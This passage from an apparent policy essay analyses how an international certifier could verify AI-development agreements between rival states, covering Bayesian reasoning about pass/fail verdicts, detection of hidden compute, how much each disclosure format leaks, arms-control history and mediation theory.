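A state with a pass is one of 780, of which 20 are cheating. State B should therefore lower its estimate from 20 percent to 20/780, or about 2.6 percent. In general, let p be the original estimate, m the share of violations that the certifier misses, and f the share of complying states that it wrongly fails. The probability of a violation after a pass is then

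pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

State B still has to decide whether 2.6 percent is low enough. In the simplest model, it attacks if the probability of a violation times the loss from a violation exceeds the loss from attacking. If the loss from a violation would be ten times the loss from attacking, State B attacks when the probability is above 10 percent. It would have attacked on its original estimate of 20 percent, but it should wait after a pass.

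If the certifier catches only half of violations, it passes 100 of the 200 violators and the same 760 complying states, so the estimated chance of a violation after a pass is 100/860, or about 11.6 percent. State B should still attack, although the verdict it receives is the same. With these figures, a pass changes State B's decision only if the certifier catches at least 58 percent of violations. A bare pass therefore reassures State B only if State B knows the certifier's error rates and believes them.

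The estimate after a pass depends most on how often the certifier misses violations. Wrongly failing 20 percent of complying states instead of 5 percent would raise it only from 2.6 to 3.0 percent. The estimate also depends strongly on State B's original suspicion, as the table shows for a certifier that wrongly fails 5 percent of complying states.

| Share of violations the certifier catches | Belief after a pass, starting from 20% | Starting from 40% | Starting from 60% |
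|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.6% | 26% | 44% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 13.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

If a state starts at 60 percent, the 90 percent certifier cannot bring it below the 10 percent threshold, so the states most likely to attack are the hardest to reassure.

A certifier also cannot reassure State B with every finding. If a pass lowers suspicion, a fail must raise it, in this case to 82 percent. The certifier still helps, because State B would attack only the 220 states that fail, 40 of them innocent, instead of all 1,000 in the example.

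The threshold is very uncertain because no government can measure its inputs well. If State B feared permanent domination and judged it 100 times as bad as attacking, its threshold would be 1 percent, and the certifier would have to catch about 96 percent of violations. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the program, the original 10 percent threshold would double to 20 percent. State B also has milder options than an attack. Still, the model explains why two governments could rationally react differently to the same pass.

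Readers could also mistake the certifier's accuracy for the probability that its verdict is right. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) illustrates this mistake with software that detects AI-written essays. If AI wrote only 1 percent of the essays, a detector that caught 95 percent of them could be right in only about 16 percent of its accusations, because most of the flagged essays would come from the much larger group of honest students. In the certifier example, 97 percent of passes and only 82 percent of fails are correct, while the certifier might advertise 90 percent accuracy.

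### Can the method be public if the findings are secret?

State B could learn the certifier's error rates without seeing any of State A's secrets, since the rates describe only the certifier. Nuclear inspection offers a partial precedent. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical goals in 1977 for how much material inspectors should be able to detect, how quickly, with what probability and with what rate of false alarms. The agency later printed these goals in its public glossary, but it keeps its plan for each country, including how often and how intensively it will inspect, in an internal document.

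An AI certifier could divide its information in a similar way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends building the equipment and procedures in the open, perhaps with rewards for outsiders who find flaws, but keeping some test questions secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass them. The certifier could also publish its rule for drawing random samples, because State A still would not know which records it would have to produce.

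The 1977 figures, however, were provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not measurements of performance. The trial inspections that would check a certifier's grades could also measure how many violations it catches, if the people hiding them tried hard to beat it. A certifier that catches 90 percent of randomly chosen violations might catch far fewer of the ones a careful cheater would attempt. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) includes this problem in a mathematical model of a warhead inspection, based on a design from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The inspectors in the model may assume that the other side would present a fake only if it thought the fake was extremely likely to pass.

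*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests how to run such trials without teaching cheaters how to evade detection. The two sides would agree beforehand on which kinds of evasion to test, disclose who pays for the work and have independent teams repeat it. For the most sensitive tests, a panel that both sides trust would keep the methods secret and release only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Daley concedes that this would create no shared assurance if the two sides distrusted the panel.

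Publishing the detection rates would also affect State A. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses the standard result from inspection theory that a rational state cheats only if the probability of being caught is below gain / (gain + penalty). If the certifier catches 90 percent of violations, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain is more than nine times the penalty. If it catches 50 percent, the gain only has to exceed the penalty. A high published rate could therefore lower State B's suspicion before the inspection starts, while State A would learn from a low one that cheating might be worthwhile.

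Publishing a separate detection rate for each method of cheating would be particularly unwise, because State A could then choose the method with the lowest rate. State B needs to know only that lowest rate.

### Why a hidden program is hard to rule out

The rate for hidden sites would probably be the lowest. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove it lacks one. Similarly, State A can open a known data center to inspectors, but cannot show them every place a data center might be.

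A certifier can check a claim about a known site by measurement. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) treats the question of whether a monitored facility is secretly training a model as a statistical test. Training adds a regular rhythm to the facility's power use, which is absent in the paper's model of ordinary inference. The certifier can look for this rhythm and work out how often it would miss a training run or raise a false alarm. It cannot do this for a site it doesn't know about, because the test requires metering the site's power.

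Baker and colleagues divide the certifier's task into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose the certifier would catch 99 percent of violations in State A's declared halls but 50 percent of those at hidden sites. State B should use the 50 percent figure, which leaves its belief at 11.6 percent after a pass, however thoroughly the certifier searched the declared halls.

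A cheater could also split a forbidden run, doing perhaps 60 percent of the work in declared halls and the rest at a hidden site, and stay under the limit in both. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how much computing power a state might hide. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because of their large cooling equipment. But if a state conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, and 10,000 could complete it in less than eight months. The estimate for hidden sites is very uncertain, and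 intelligence agencies may find more than public researchers can.

Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors in other fields handle the same problem. These inspectors start from a state's declarations, check them for omissions and inconsistencies, and track any essential ingredient in limited supply. For AI, that ingredient is chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding secret data centers. The certifier would then try to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a violation.

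This lets the certifier check by arithmetic whether a hidden run was possible, but it requires a nearly complete account of the state's chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, or 12,800 chips working without a break from January through June. If State A owned two million chips, the certifier would have to account for more than 99 percent of them to rule out such a run. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

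Random inspections can also quantify the risk. Parshall considers a cheater who spreads a run of 10²⁶ operations across about 130 clusters of 16 chips, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. The United States has roughly 235,000 sites that could hide such a cluster. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the cheater's clusters within two years. If the inspectors found nothing and never raised false alarms, State B's belief would fall from 20 percent to about 1.2 percent.

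However, Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the power grid data and that they find every cluster at the sites they visit. The first assumption is reasonable for an American agency working in the United States, but inspectors in State A would be relying on data from a grid that belongs to State A.

### Three inspections or seven?

Even with good estimates of all these risks, the two states would have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley gives the example of the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty would have needed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley treats each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about procedures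 and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

Scientists could have calculated how often inspections would detect cheating, but the number of inspections needed also depended on how much risk of cheating the American government would accept, which only the government could decide. In an invented example, seismographs record 50 doubtful tremors a year, and a cheating Soviet Union would have hidden ten tests among them. Seven random inspections would have found at least one test 81 percent of the time, and three would have found one 50 percent of the time. If the government first thought cheating 20 percent likely, its estimate would have fallen to 4.5 percent after seven clean inspections and 11 percent after three. Three would have been enough if the government accepted a 12 percent chance of cheating, but not if it accepted only 10 percent.

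Harack and colleagues consider a system for verifying AI agreements that checks 80 percent of State A's computing hardware perfectly and the other 20 percent not at all. In their view, whether that gap is acceptable depends on the political purpose of the agreement. It also depends on whether State A can tell which hardware the certifier is watching. If it can't, it has an 80 percent chance of being caught wherever it cheats. If it can, it will cheat on the unchecked 20 percent, and the chance of detection falls to zero.

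Rivals may refuse the inspections needed for greater certainty, even if a certifier has enough staff to carry them out. In Parshall's estimates for small clusters hidden inside much larger businesses, raising the chance of detection from 90 to 99 percent would increase the number of inspections from about 5,350 to 9,780 a year. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year, so the staffing is manageable. But in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on seven foreign inspections, and a certifier would be asking for thousands of visits to private businesses.

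Opponents of an agreement can also keep raising the standard for verification. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how critics of the test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions, and the critics chose the ones most favorable to a cheater. An AI agreement would be open to similar arguments about hidden chips.

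A graded statement of "97 percent" would give opponents of the agreement in State B the remaining 3 percent to campaign against, while a pass would give them no figure. But a pass does not remove the risk, and a government that had relied on one would be in a weak position if critics later showed how much uncertainty it concealed. The government would be safer defending the level of risk publicly when it signs the agreement. US Secretary of State George Shultz did this for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988. In testimony that Harack and colleagues quote, he told the Senate that "absolute, 100 percent verification" did not exist, but that the treaty's layers of inspection were good enough.

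### Competence, honesty and access

State B may think that the certifier is incompetent or dishonest, or that State A has not let it see enough. More detail eases some of these doubts much more than others.

If State B doubts the certifier's **competence**, it is unsure how many violations the certifier misses. Suppose it thinks the certifier is equally likely to catch 90 percent or 50 percent of them. It should use the average of 70 percent, so a pass would lower its estimate of the chance of a violation to 7.3 percent. A graded statement would add little, because a certifier that inspects badly may also grade badly. A detailed report would be more useful, since State B's analysts could repeat the calculations and find mistakes. But they could not detect a faulty power meter from its readings unless those readings conflicted with other evidence.

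A record of performance in realistic trials, or a second team, would best reassure State B. Suppose two independent teams each catch only half of violations. A pass from either team alone would leave State B's belief that State A is violating at 11.6 percent, but passes from both would lower it to 6.5 percent, below State B's threshold. A third or fourth pass from the same team would be worth much less, because that team might be missing the same thing every time.

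Doubts about the certifier's honesty weaken short statements more. If State B puts the chance that State A has bribed the certifier above about 37 percent, a pass cannot bring its suspicion below the threshold, even if an honest certifier would catch 90 percent of violations. A graded statement does not help, since a certifier that would sell a pass would also sell a "99 percent" rating.

A detailed report helps only where State B can check it against its own intelligence. Where it cannot, State B would be better off with direct control over part of the process, such as its own computers for the sealed tests or a digital signature on each meter reading that the certifier could not forge. These measures would also improve a pass/fail verdict and would reveal much less than a full report.

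Harack and colleagues expect the inspecting state to trust a human assessor somewhat more than a purely automated test, while the inspected state would worry that the human might remember or pass on secrets. An automated test may therefore reassure the inspected state but be less convincing to the inspecting state.

A certifier's honesty and skill are not enough if it lacks **access**. The IAEA's inspections once concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared. Listner, Canty and colleagues trace the reform of this system to the failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. The agency began to ask whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

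What the IAEA now certifies depends on its access. Where a state has accepted the additional agreement, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. This means it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities that would cause concern, which is weaker than proof that none exist. Where a state has only the basic agreement, the agency does not report that undeclared facilities are absent (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Even with the extra access, it relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find hidden facilities.

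An AI certifier should follow the same practice and refuse to pass a claim about the whole country if it has seen only the declared sites. If it graded its evidence separately, State B would know that access was poor. A detailed report could also list the places the certifier had not visited and the chips it had not traced, so State B would know where to direct its satellites. But even from a thousand pages on 31 declared halls, State B would learn almost nothing about an undeclared 32nd.

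Staged disclosure is the least useful form in this case because it releases more information when a meter reading or a record looks wrong, and a hidden site has no meter and submits no records. The procedure could work as designed for years without reaching its second step, leaving State B's main worry unaddressed. To address it, the agreement would have to let the certifier open an investigation in response to missing chips or a tip from State B, as well as a problem at a declared site.

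## How much each form gives away

Evidence that reassures State B could also help it copy State A's program, judge how far ahead State A is, or plan an attack. Each use depends on a different kind of secret.

### Industrial, strategic and military secrets

Industrial secrets are the means of building AI, such as model weights, code, training data and methods. A rival that obtains them can catch up without paying for the research. Strategic secrets show how far along a program is, for instance what its best unreleased model can do or how quickly it could bring more chips into use. Military secrets show where the program is vulnerable, for instance which substation powers the largest data hall or which halls are used for intelligence work.

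Inspectors have long had to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA's standard agreement, which Scher and colleagues quote, obliges the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". But governments have historically worried more about leaks that endanger their security, according to Baker and colleagues. AI makes the two kinds of secret harder to separate, because the training method that gives a company its commercial lead may also give its country a military one.

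State A may not know everything that a test of its model could reveal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some verification methods could uncover previously unknown properties of a model and so advance a rival's capabilities. For example, a test for one forbidden skill might show that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

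### How many bits does a statement carry?

A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, and a five-level grade can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The table shows the maximum for each form over five years of quarterly statements. It assumes 3,000 characters per page and eight bits per character.

| Form | One statement | Twenty statements |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail verdict | 1 bit | 20 bits |
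| Five-level grade | 2.3 bits | 46 bits |
| Whole-number percentage plus one of five evidence grades | 9 bits | 180 bits |
| Staged disclosure, with one ten-page finding in five years | 1 bit, or 240,000 for the finding | About 240,000 bits |
| Detailed report of 200 pages | About 5 million bits | About 100 million bits |

These are upper limits. If State B already expects a pass 95 percent of the time, each verdict carries 0.29 bits on average, and twenty carry fewer than six. Ordinary prose is repetitive, so a 200-page report contains much less information than its file size suggests. But the report might come with raw data, and a single power meter that records a two-byte reading every second produces 1.4 million bits a day.

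Even 100 million bits is tiny compared with a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Because of this gap, Baker and colleagues would let sealed tests report more than yes or no.

The gap protects methods much less. Baker and colleagues use "code" mainly to mean the training algorithms, including the model's architecture and the settings for the training run. A description of these can be very short. Two kilobytes hold about 50 lines of code, which may be enough to explain an improvement that took a research team months to find. The rival can then train its own model without stealing the weights.

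### When one bit is too many

The number of bits disclosed does not measure the harm they could do. Naming one of State A's 31 sites takes fewer than five bits, but a saboteur could use that name to choose a target. A terabyte of routine temperature readings might be useless to an adversary.

The most damaging disclosure could be the verdict itself. Suppose the claim is "State A has no AI system that can replace its best AI researchers", and the certifier reports a fail. State B has learned only one bit, but if it believes such a system would give State A a permanent lead, that bit may be the most important intelligence it ever receives. By the definition used so far, this is not leakage, because State B has learned only whether the claim is true. A pass could also be harmful, since State B would learn that State A had not yet built such a system and that there was still time to build one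 first.

How much a statement gives away depends as much on the wording of the claim as on whether the certifier reports a verdict or detailed findings. A claim about conduct, such as "State A declared every training run above the limit", gives away less than a claim about capability, because a state can pass it at any stage of progress. The disadvantage is that State B may fear State A's capability more than its conduct.

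Repeated verdicts can also reveal a precise figure if the recipient chooses the questions. Suppose State B knows only that State A's largest training run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. State B asks whether the run exceeded 10²⁶, then picks the next threshold according to the answer. After ten verdicts, it would know the run's size to within about half a percent. The two states can prevent this by fixing the claims and thresholds for several years at a time.

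Staged disclosure needs similar care because State B can learn from the course of an investigation as well as its result. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds that, in debates between AI systems, even accurate transcripts can gradually disclose a hypothesis that one side wants to hide. It recommends measuring the total disclosure, including what an aborted exchange reveals. If a certifier dropped its questions about one hall after State A invoked national security, State B would have a good idea of what the hall was for.

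### The transparency-security trade-off

Governments have rejected arms control because of such leaks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models the choice as a repeated game between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to stop it. In each round, the rival either offers the first state a settlement or acts against it through invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. The first state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and, if it accepts, whether to arm in secret. Both states would save money by agreeing to restraint, but an agreement has to meet two requirements.

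The transparency requirement is that monitors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it does not pay. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one round, G the value of success to the cheater, k the cost of trying, and τ the chance that monitors detect the attempt. Let S be what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is also the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, cheating does not pay if

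S[λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the effort succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitors catch it first. With invented values of 20 for S, 100 for G, 2 for k and 10 percent for λ, monitors need to catch at least a third of attempts. If only λ, the chance of quick success, changes and doubles to 20 percent, they need to catch 88 percent.

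The security requirement limits how much monitoring a deal can include. Monitors may learn things that would help the rival in a war or an arms race, and if they learn enough, the rival will prefer to abandon the deal and use that advantage. Suppose inspections that catch more than 60 percent of attempts would reveal that much. In the slower case, the two sides can agree on any detection rate between 33 and 60 percent. In the faster case, they need a rate of 88 percent, so no agreement is possible.

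Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting the forbidden weapon was or how quickly it could be built. For AI, this means that rapid progress alone would not rule out an agreement. It would require more monitoring, and the agreement would fail only if that monitoring revealed too much.

The history of the 1920s and 1930s fits the model well. The great powers limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Those limits would have needed inspectors, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

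Inspections were technically possible, since the Allies had already supervised German disarmament and thought the supervision had worked. But Britain refused to accept them at home. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material were, and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared the French would stop believing the promise. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

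During the Cold War, the superpowers again found it easiest to limit weapons they could count from a distance. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972 (SALT I), after satellites made it possible to monitor missiles without inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was harder to verify because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar.

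The two sides resolved this by narrowing the inspections. The United States proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal no details of the permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations but judged the system good enough. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections to inspectors were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength.

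There is some reason for caution about Coe and Vaynman's theory, because officials who claim that inspections would expose vital secrets may be protecting themselves, which can make the trade-off between inspection and security look worse than it is. Coe and Vaynman also say that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming over two centuries. That figure shows how important their cases were, but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Their evidence is strongest where the same governments changed their minds after the monitoring changed, as they did over intermediate-range missiles.

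Coe and Vaynman propose, as one solution, a neutral certifier that reports only pass or fail. This would in principle avoid the trade-off completely, but the rival may plant spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. The bit counts do not cover this risk, since they measure only what the certifier writes and not what its staff see.

Some claims are hard to check without exposing the secret to people. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants evidence about an AI-designed drug molecule before investing. The check requires a laboratory test, so somebody outside the AI system has to handle the molecule. Similarly, an expert judging whether a model gives serious help with biological weapons may have to read its answers.

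### Can a certifier separate the signal from the secret?

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and finds that data centers are large, fixed and fairly easy to see, like missile silos, but that their purpose is not visible from the outside. In this they resemble a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The same chips may serve customers one day and military planners the next. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast State A can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks lie.

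Daley proposes "filterability" as the standard for monitoring. The system itself must separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not see. The inspected state must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The missile sensor came close to meeting this standard. Daley calls it a conjecture that a system for monitoring AI could do the same against a hostile state.

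The sealed computers described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* are an attempt to filter what the inspecting side, State B, learns. Yet even the hashes that State B receives may reveal something. If the computers made one hash for each gigabyte of network traffic, State B could count the hashes to see when State A's data hall was busy. State A could hide this by sending dummy traffic at quiet times, though that would use extra electricity and equipment.

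Better analysis makes such harmless-looking data more revealing. Daley expects that a series of certificates could show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine both with satellite images, job advertisements, research papers and power use. State A also has to consider what future AI systems might find in data that State B has stored for years.

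Daley describes a feedback loop. State A restricts the data it provides because it fears what State B could infer from it. State B is then less sure that State A is complying, and State B's domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification. This requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes State A more afraid of spying. A technical improvement in monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

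The loop should affect the four forms differently. If the certifier issues 20 pass/fail verdicts on a fixed schedule and in a fixed format, no future software could extract more than 20 bits from them, though State B might find new uses for those bits. A 200-page file has no such practical limit, and analysts might learn something new from it every year. The advantage of short statements therefore grows as AI improves, but State B may still demand more inspections to support them.

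A certifier could test how well its filter works. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that shows a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that success there does not show that a whole inspection system can be filtered when a hostile state is trying to exploit it. Daley wants the tests to cover repeated questions and information combined from several sources.

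To test how much its statements reveal, the certifier could have a team play State B and try to guess which of 16 equally likely training methods State A is using. Without the statements, the team would be right one time in 16. If the statements raise that to one time in four, they have made a correct guess four times as likely, which is a leak of two bits by one common measure. The certifier could then shorten or round its statements and repeat the test. A good result would show only that this team had failed, and State B's intelligence service might be more skillful.

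Another approach is to cap the total information disclosed. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the proposal for an AI auditor that answers simple questions about private files, limits how many questions the other side can ask. Its mathematical bound on what a hostile questioner could extract is about 80 bits per session. This would protect a large model very well. But 20 sessions would add up to 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text, enough to give the address of a data center and describe its weakest point. State A would also need the right to refuse questions unrelated to the claim.

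### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja think this caution is largely unnecessary. They argue that whole-lab inspection would change little because states can already steal AI companies' trade secrets. Employees change jobs often, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government could bribe or coerce some of them, break in through flaws in networking software, or hide spyware in hardware before a company installs it. They predict that if one country raced ahead, its secrets would soon spread to its rival, which would end up with equally good algorithms.

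There is some evidence of poor security at leading companies. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites a database that the Chinese company DeepSeek left open to anyone. This shows carelessness, but it does not show that a foreign state obtained the company's weights or training methods. Choussat and Khoja also argue mainly from how easy theft would be. They do not count actual thefts or show that a laboratory caught up through theft.

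Even if theft is common, inspectors would probably learn more than spies. A spy gets fragments, often late, and can't be sure they are genuine. Inspectors allowed to read a company's messages, code and experiment logs would get nearly everything at once, directly from the source. State A's loss from inspection is the difference between what inspectors learn and what spies would have learned anyway. If spies would have obtained 60 percent of its methods after six months, full access gives away the other 40 percent and reveals the 60 percent six months sooner.

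That difference also depends on how well companies protect their secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research and proposes securing algorithmic secrets and data as part of an agreement. Securing them would make it harder for a covert project to use the results of forbidden research. It would also weaken the argument for open inspection, because inspectors would see secrets that spies could no longer easily get.

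The argument that secrets leak anyway applies mainly to industrial secrets. Governments have historically worried less about these than about threats to their security. The argument also applies to some strategic secrets, since employees who change jobs know roughly what their old company was about to release. But stolen information about progress goes out of date within months, while inspectors could report every week.

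The argument is weakest for military secrets. A researcher's messages about a new training method reveal little about a data center's backup generators. Choussat and Khoja propose giving inspectors physical access to data centers and, by their comparison, as much visibility as a company's chief information security officer, whose job includes knowing where the company is vulnerable. They also expect that if one country refused or withdrew access, the other could slow that country's AI development through sabotage, including cyberattacks on chips and training data. State A would therefore have good reason to fear that inspectors were helping to plan a later attack.

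The locations of large data centers are an exception, because satellites can already find most of them. Nuclear history is also encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States even accepted cameras and inspectors close to secret centrifuge designs, with many precautions.

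But the superpowers also had missile submarines at sea, which could have survived an attack on every base on the list. A state that trains its best models in three or four data halls has no such reserve. It might accept that its rival knows where the halls are but still refuse to let anyone report how they are cooled.

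## Whether a certifier should tell a rival everything it knows

State A would keep the cooling of its data halls secret to protect itself, so State B would get a less reassuring report. The two states accept this limit in order to have any inspection at all. Withholding information may also help prevent an attack, because a rival that learns everything may learn that an attack would succeed. Economists who study mediation have found that a mediator can sometimes prevent a war by keeping a strong state unsure whether its opponent is weak.

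### A mediator who can only recommend

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, imagine two states that both claim the same prize, such as a piece of territory. Each is either strong or weak, and only that state knows which. War destroys part of the prize, and a strong state fighting a weak one wins most of what remains. The two would do better on average by dividing the prize peacefully. But a strong state wants more than half if it thinks its opponent is probably weak, and a weak state is tempted to claim that it is strong.

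A mediator meets each state in private and asks how strong it is. The mediator has no army, money or intelligence service, and can only recommend a division or give up. If either state rejects the recommendation, the two states fight.

Suppose war leaves 70 percent of the prize. A strong state fighting a weak one takes 90 percent of what is left, which gives it 63 percent of the original prize and its opponent 7 percent. Evenly matched states expect 35 percent each. If 40 percent of states are strong, a strong state expects 0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 35, or about 52 percent, from a war, so it will refuse an equal split. If nobody offers anything else, war follows whenever at least one state is strong, which is 64 percent of the time.

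A strong state would accept half if it were surer that its opponent was strong too. If it believes its opponent is strong with probability s, it expects to get 63 − 28s percent from war, which is 50 or less when s is at least about 46 percent. It starts at 40 percent, so the mediator has to raise its belief by about six points.

The mediator can do this by mixing its recommendations according to a rule both states know. With these numbers, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the following rule.

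| What the states report | Equal split | 63 to 37 | Mediator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 58% | Never | 42% |
| One strong, one weak | 45% | 55%, with the larger share for the strong state | Never |
| Both weak | 94% | 6%, with the larger share assigned at random | Never |

Of every 1,000 strong states, 400 face a strong opponent, and the mediator recommends an equal split to 233 of them. The other 600 face a weak opponent, and 269 of them get the same recommendation. A strong state offered half can therefore infer a 46 percent chance (233/502) that its opponent is strong, which is just enough for it to accept. A strong state offered 63 percent can tell that its opponent is weak, but it has no reason to fight because a war would bring it no more.

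The unequal splits between weak states serve a different purpose. Without them, a strong state could pose as weak, take an equal split as a sign that its opponent really was weak, and then attack.

Hörner and colleagues prove that this mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement. In the example, the arbitrator would order a division of 57 to 43 between a strong state and a weak one. A mediator could not recommend that openly, since the strong state would realize its opponent was weak and fight for 63. The mediator can instead recommend 63 for the strong state in some disputes and 50 in others, which also averages 57. War breaks out in 6.7 percent of disputes under either system. If the two states instead told each other their strength directly, the lowest rate they could reach in simple, honest talks would be 12.1 percent.

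### Why the mediator must sometimes walk away

All of the remaining wars are between two strong states. Each would gladly take half if it knew the other was strong. The mediator knows that both are strong, yet it gives up on 42 percent of these pairs.

Without the walkouts, weak states would bluff. A weak state that tells the truth can expect about 47 percent of the prize. If the mediator gave an equal split to every pair that claimed to be strong, a weak state could expect 54 percent by falsely claiming to be strong. The walkouts lower the bluffer's expected share to 47 percent, because it may end up in a war with a strong state and keep only 7 percent of the prize.

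This rule is hard to follow because the mediator must abandon two states that it knows would accept a deal. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator who cannot commit to walking away may do no better than direct talks. A certifier would face similar pressure to stay if its rules required it to withdraw while a last-minute settlement was still possible.

### The laboratory test

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the idea on 144 people, mostly students, at Columbia University. Pairs of players had 100 points to divide. If they fought, the total shrank to 70, and a strong player facing a weak one took it all. Each player had a one-half chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one-third chance in the rest. Everyone played 20 rounds of direct talks and 20 with a computer mediator that followed the optimal rule, and the rule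 stayed displayed on a screen in the room. They also played rounds in which another participant acted as mediator.

| | Half of players strong | One-third strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it to their opponent | 31% | 30% |
| Weak players who admitted it to the computer | 57% | 64% |
| Peace after direct talks | 57% | 49% |
| Peace with the computer mediator | 55% | 46% |
| Peace with a human mediator | 50% | 40% |
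| Peace that theory predicts with the best mediator | 87.5% | 77.8% |

Confidentiality made weak players about twice as honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not make peace more common. Many weak players still bluffed, which led the computer to give up more often. When half of the players were strong, strong players who had reported their strength truthfully also rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

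Casella and colleagues trace those rejections to a weakness in the theory. The best rule raises a strong state's belief that its opponent is strong just enough for it to accept half. In the earlier example, if one weak state in ten bluffed, a strong state offered half would think its opponent 45.7 percent likely to be strong instead of 46.4 percent, and should fight. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying has this effect whenever the best rule relies on concealment. The players were more peaceful than this suggests, perhaps because they lost little by choosing wrongly. In the same sessions, 93 percent of them lost less than 5 percent of their best possible payoff when they played the strong side.

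Concealment cannot explain the whole shortfall, though. When one-third of the players were strong, the best rule hid nothing, because any offer revealed what the opponent had reported. The rate of peace was still more than 30 points below the prediction.

Casella and colleagues suggest, but did not test, designing a rule with some slack. In the earlier example, the mediator could recommend an equal split to only 30 percent of the mixed pairs and give up on 53 percent of the strong pairs. A strong state offered half would then think its opponent 51 percent likely to be strong, and still about 50 percent likely if one weak state in ten bluffed. If everyone was honest, war would break out in 8.5 percent of disputes, which is worse than 6.7 percent but better than 12.1 percent.

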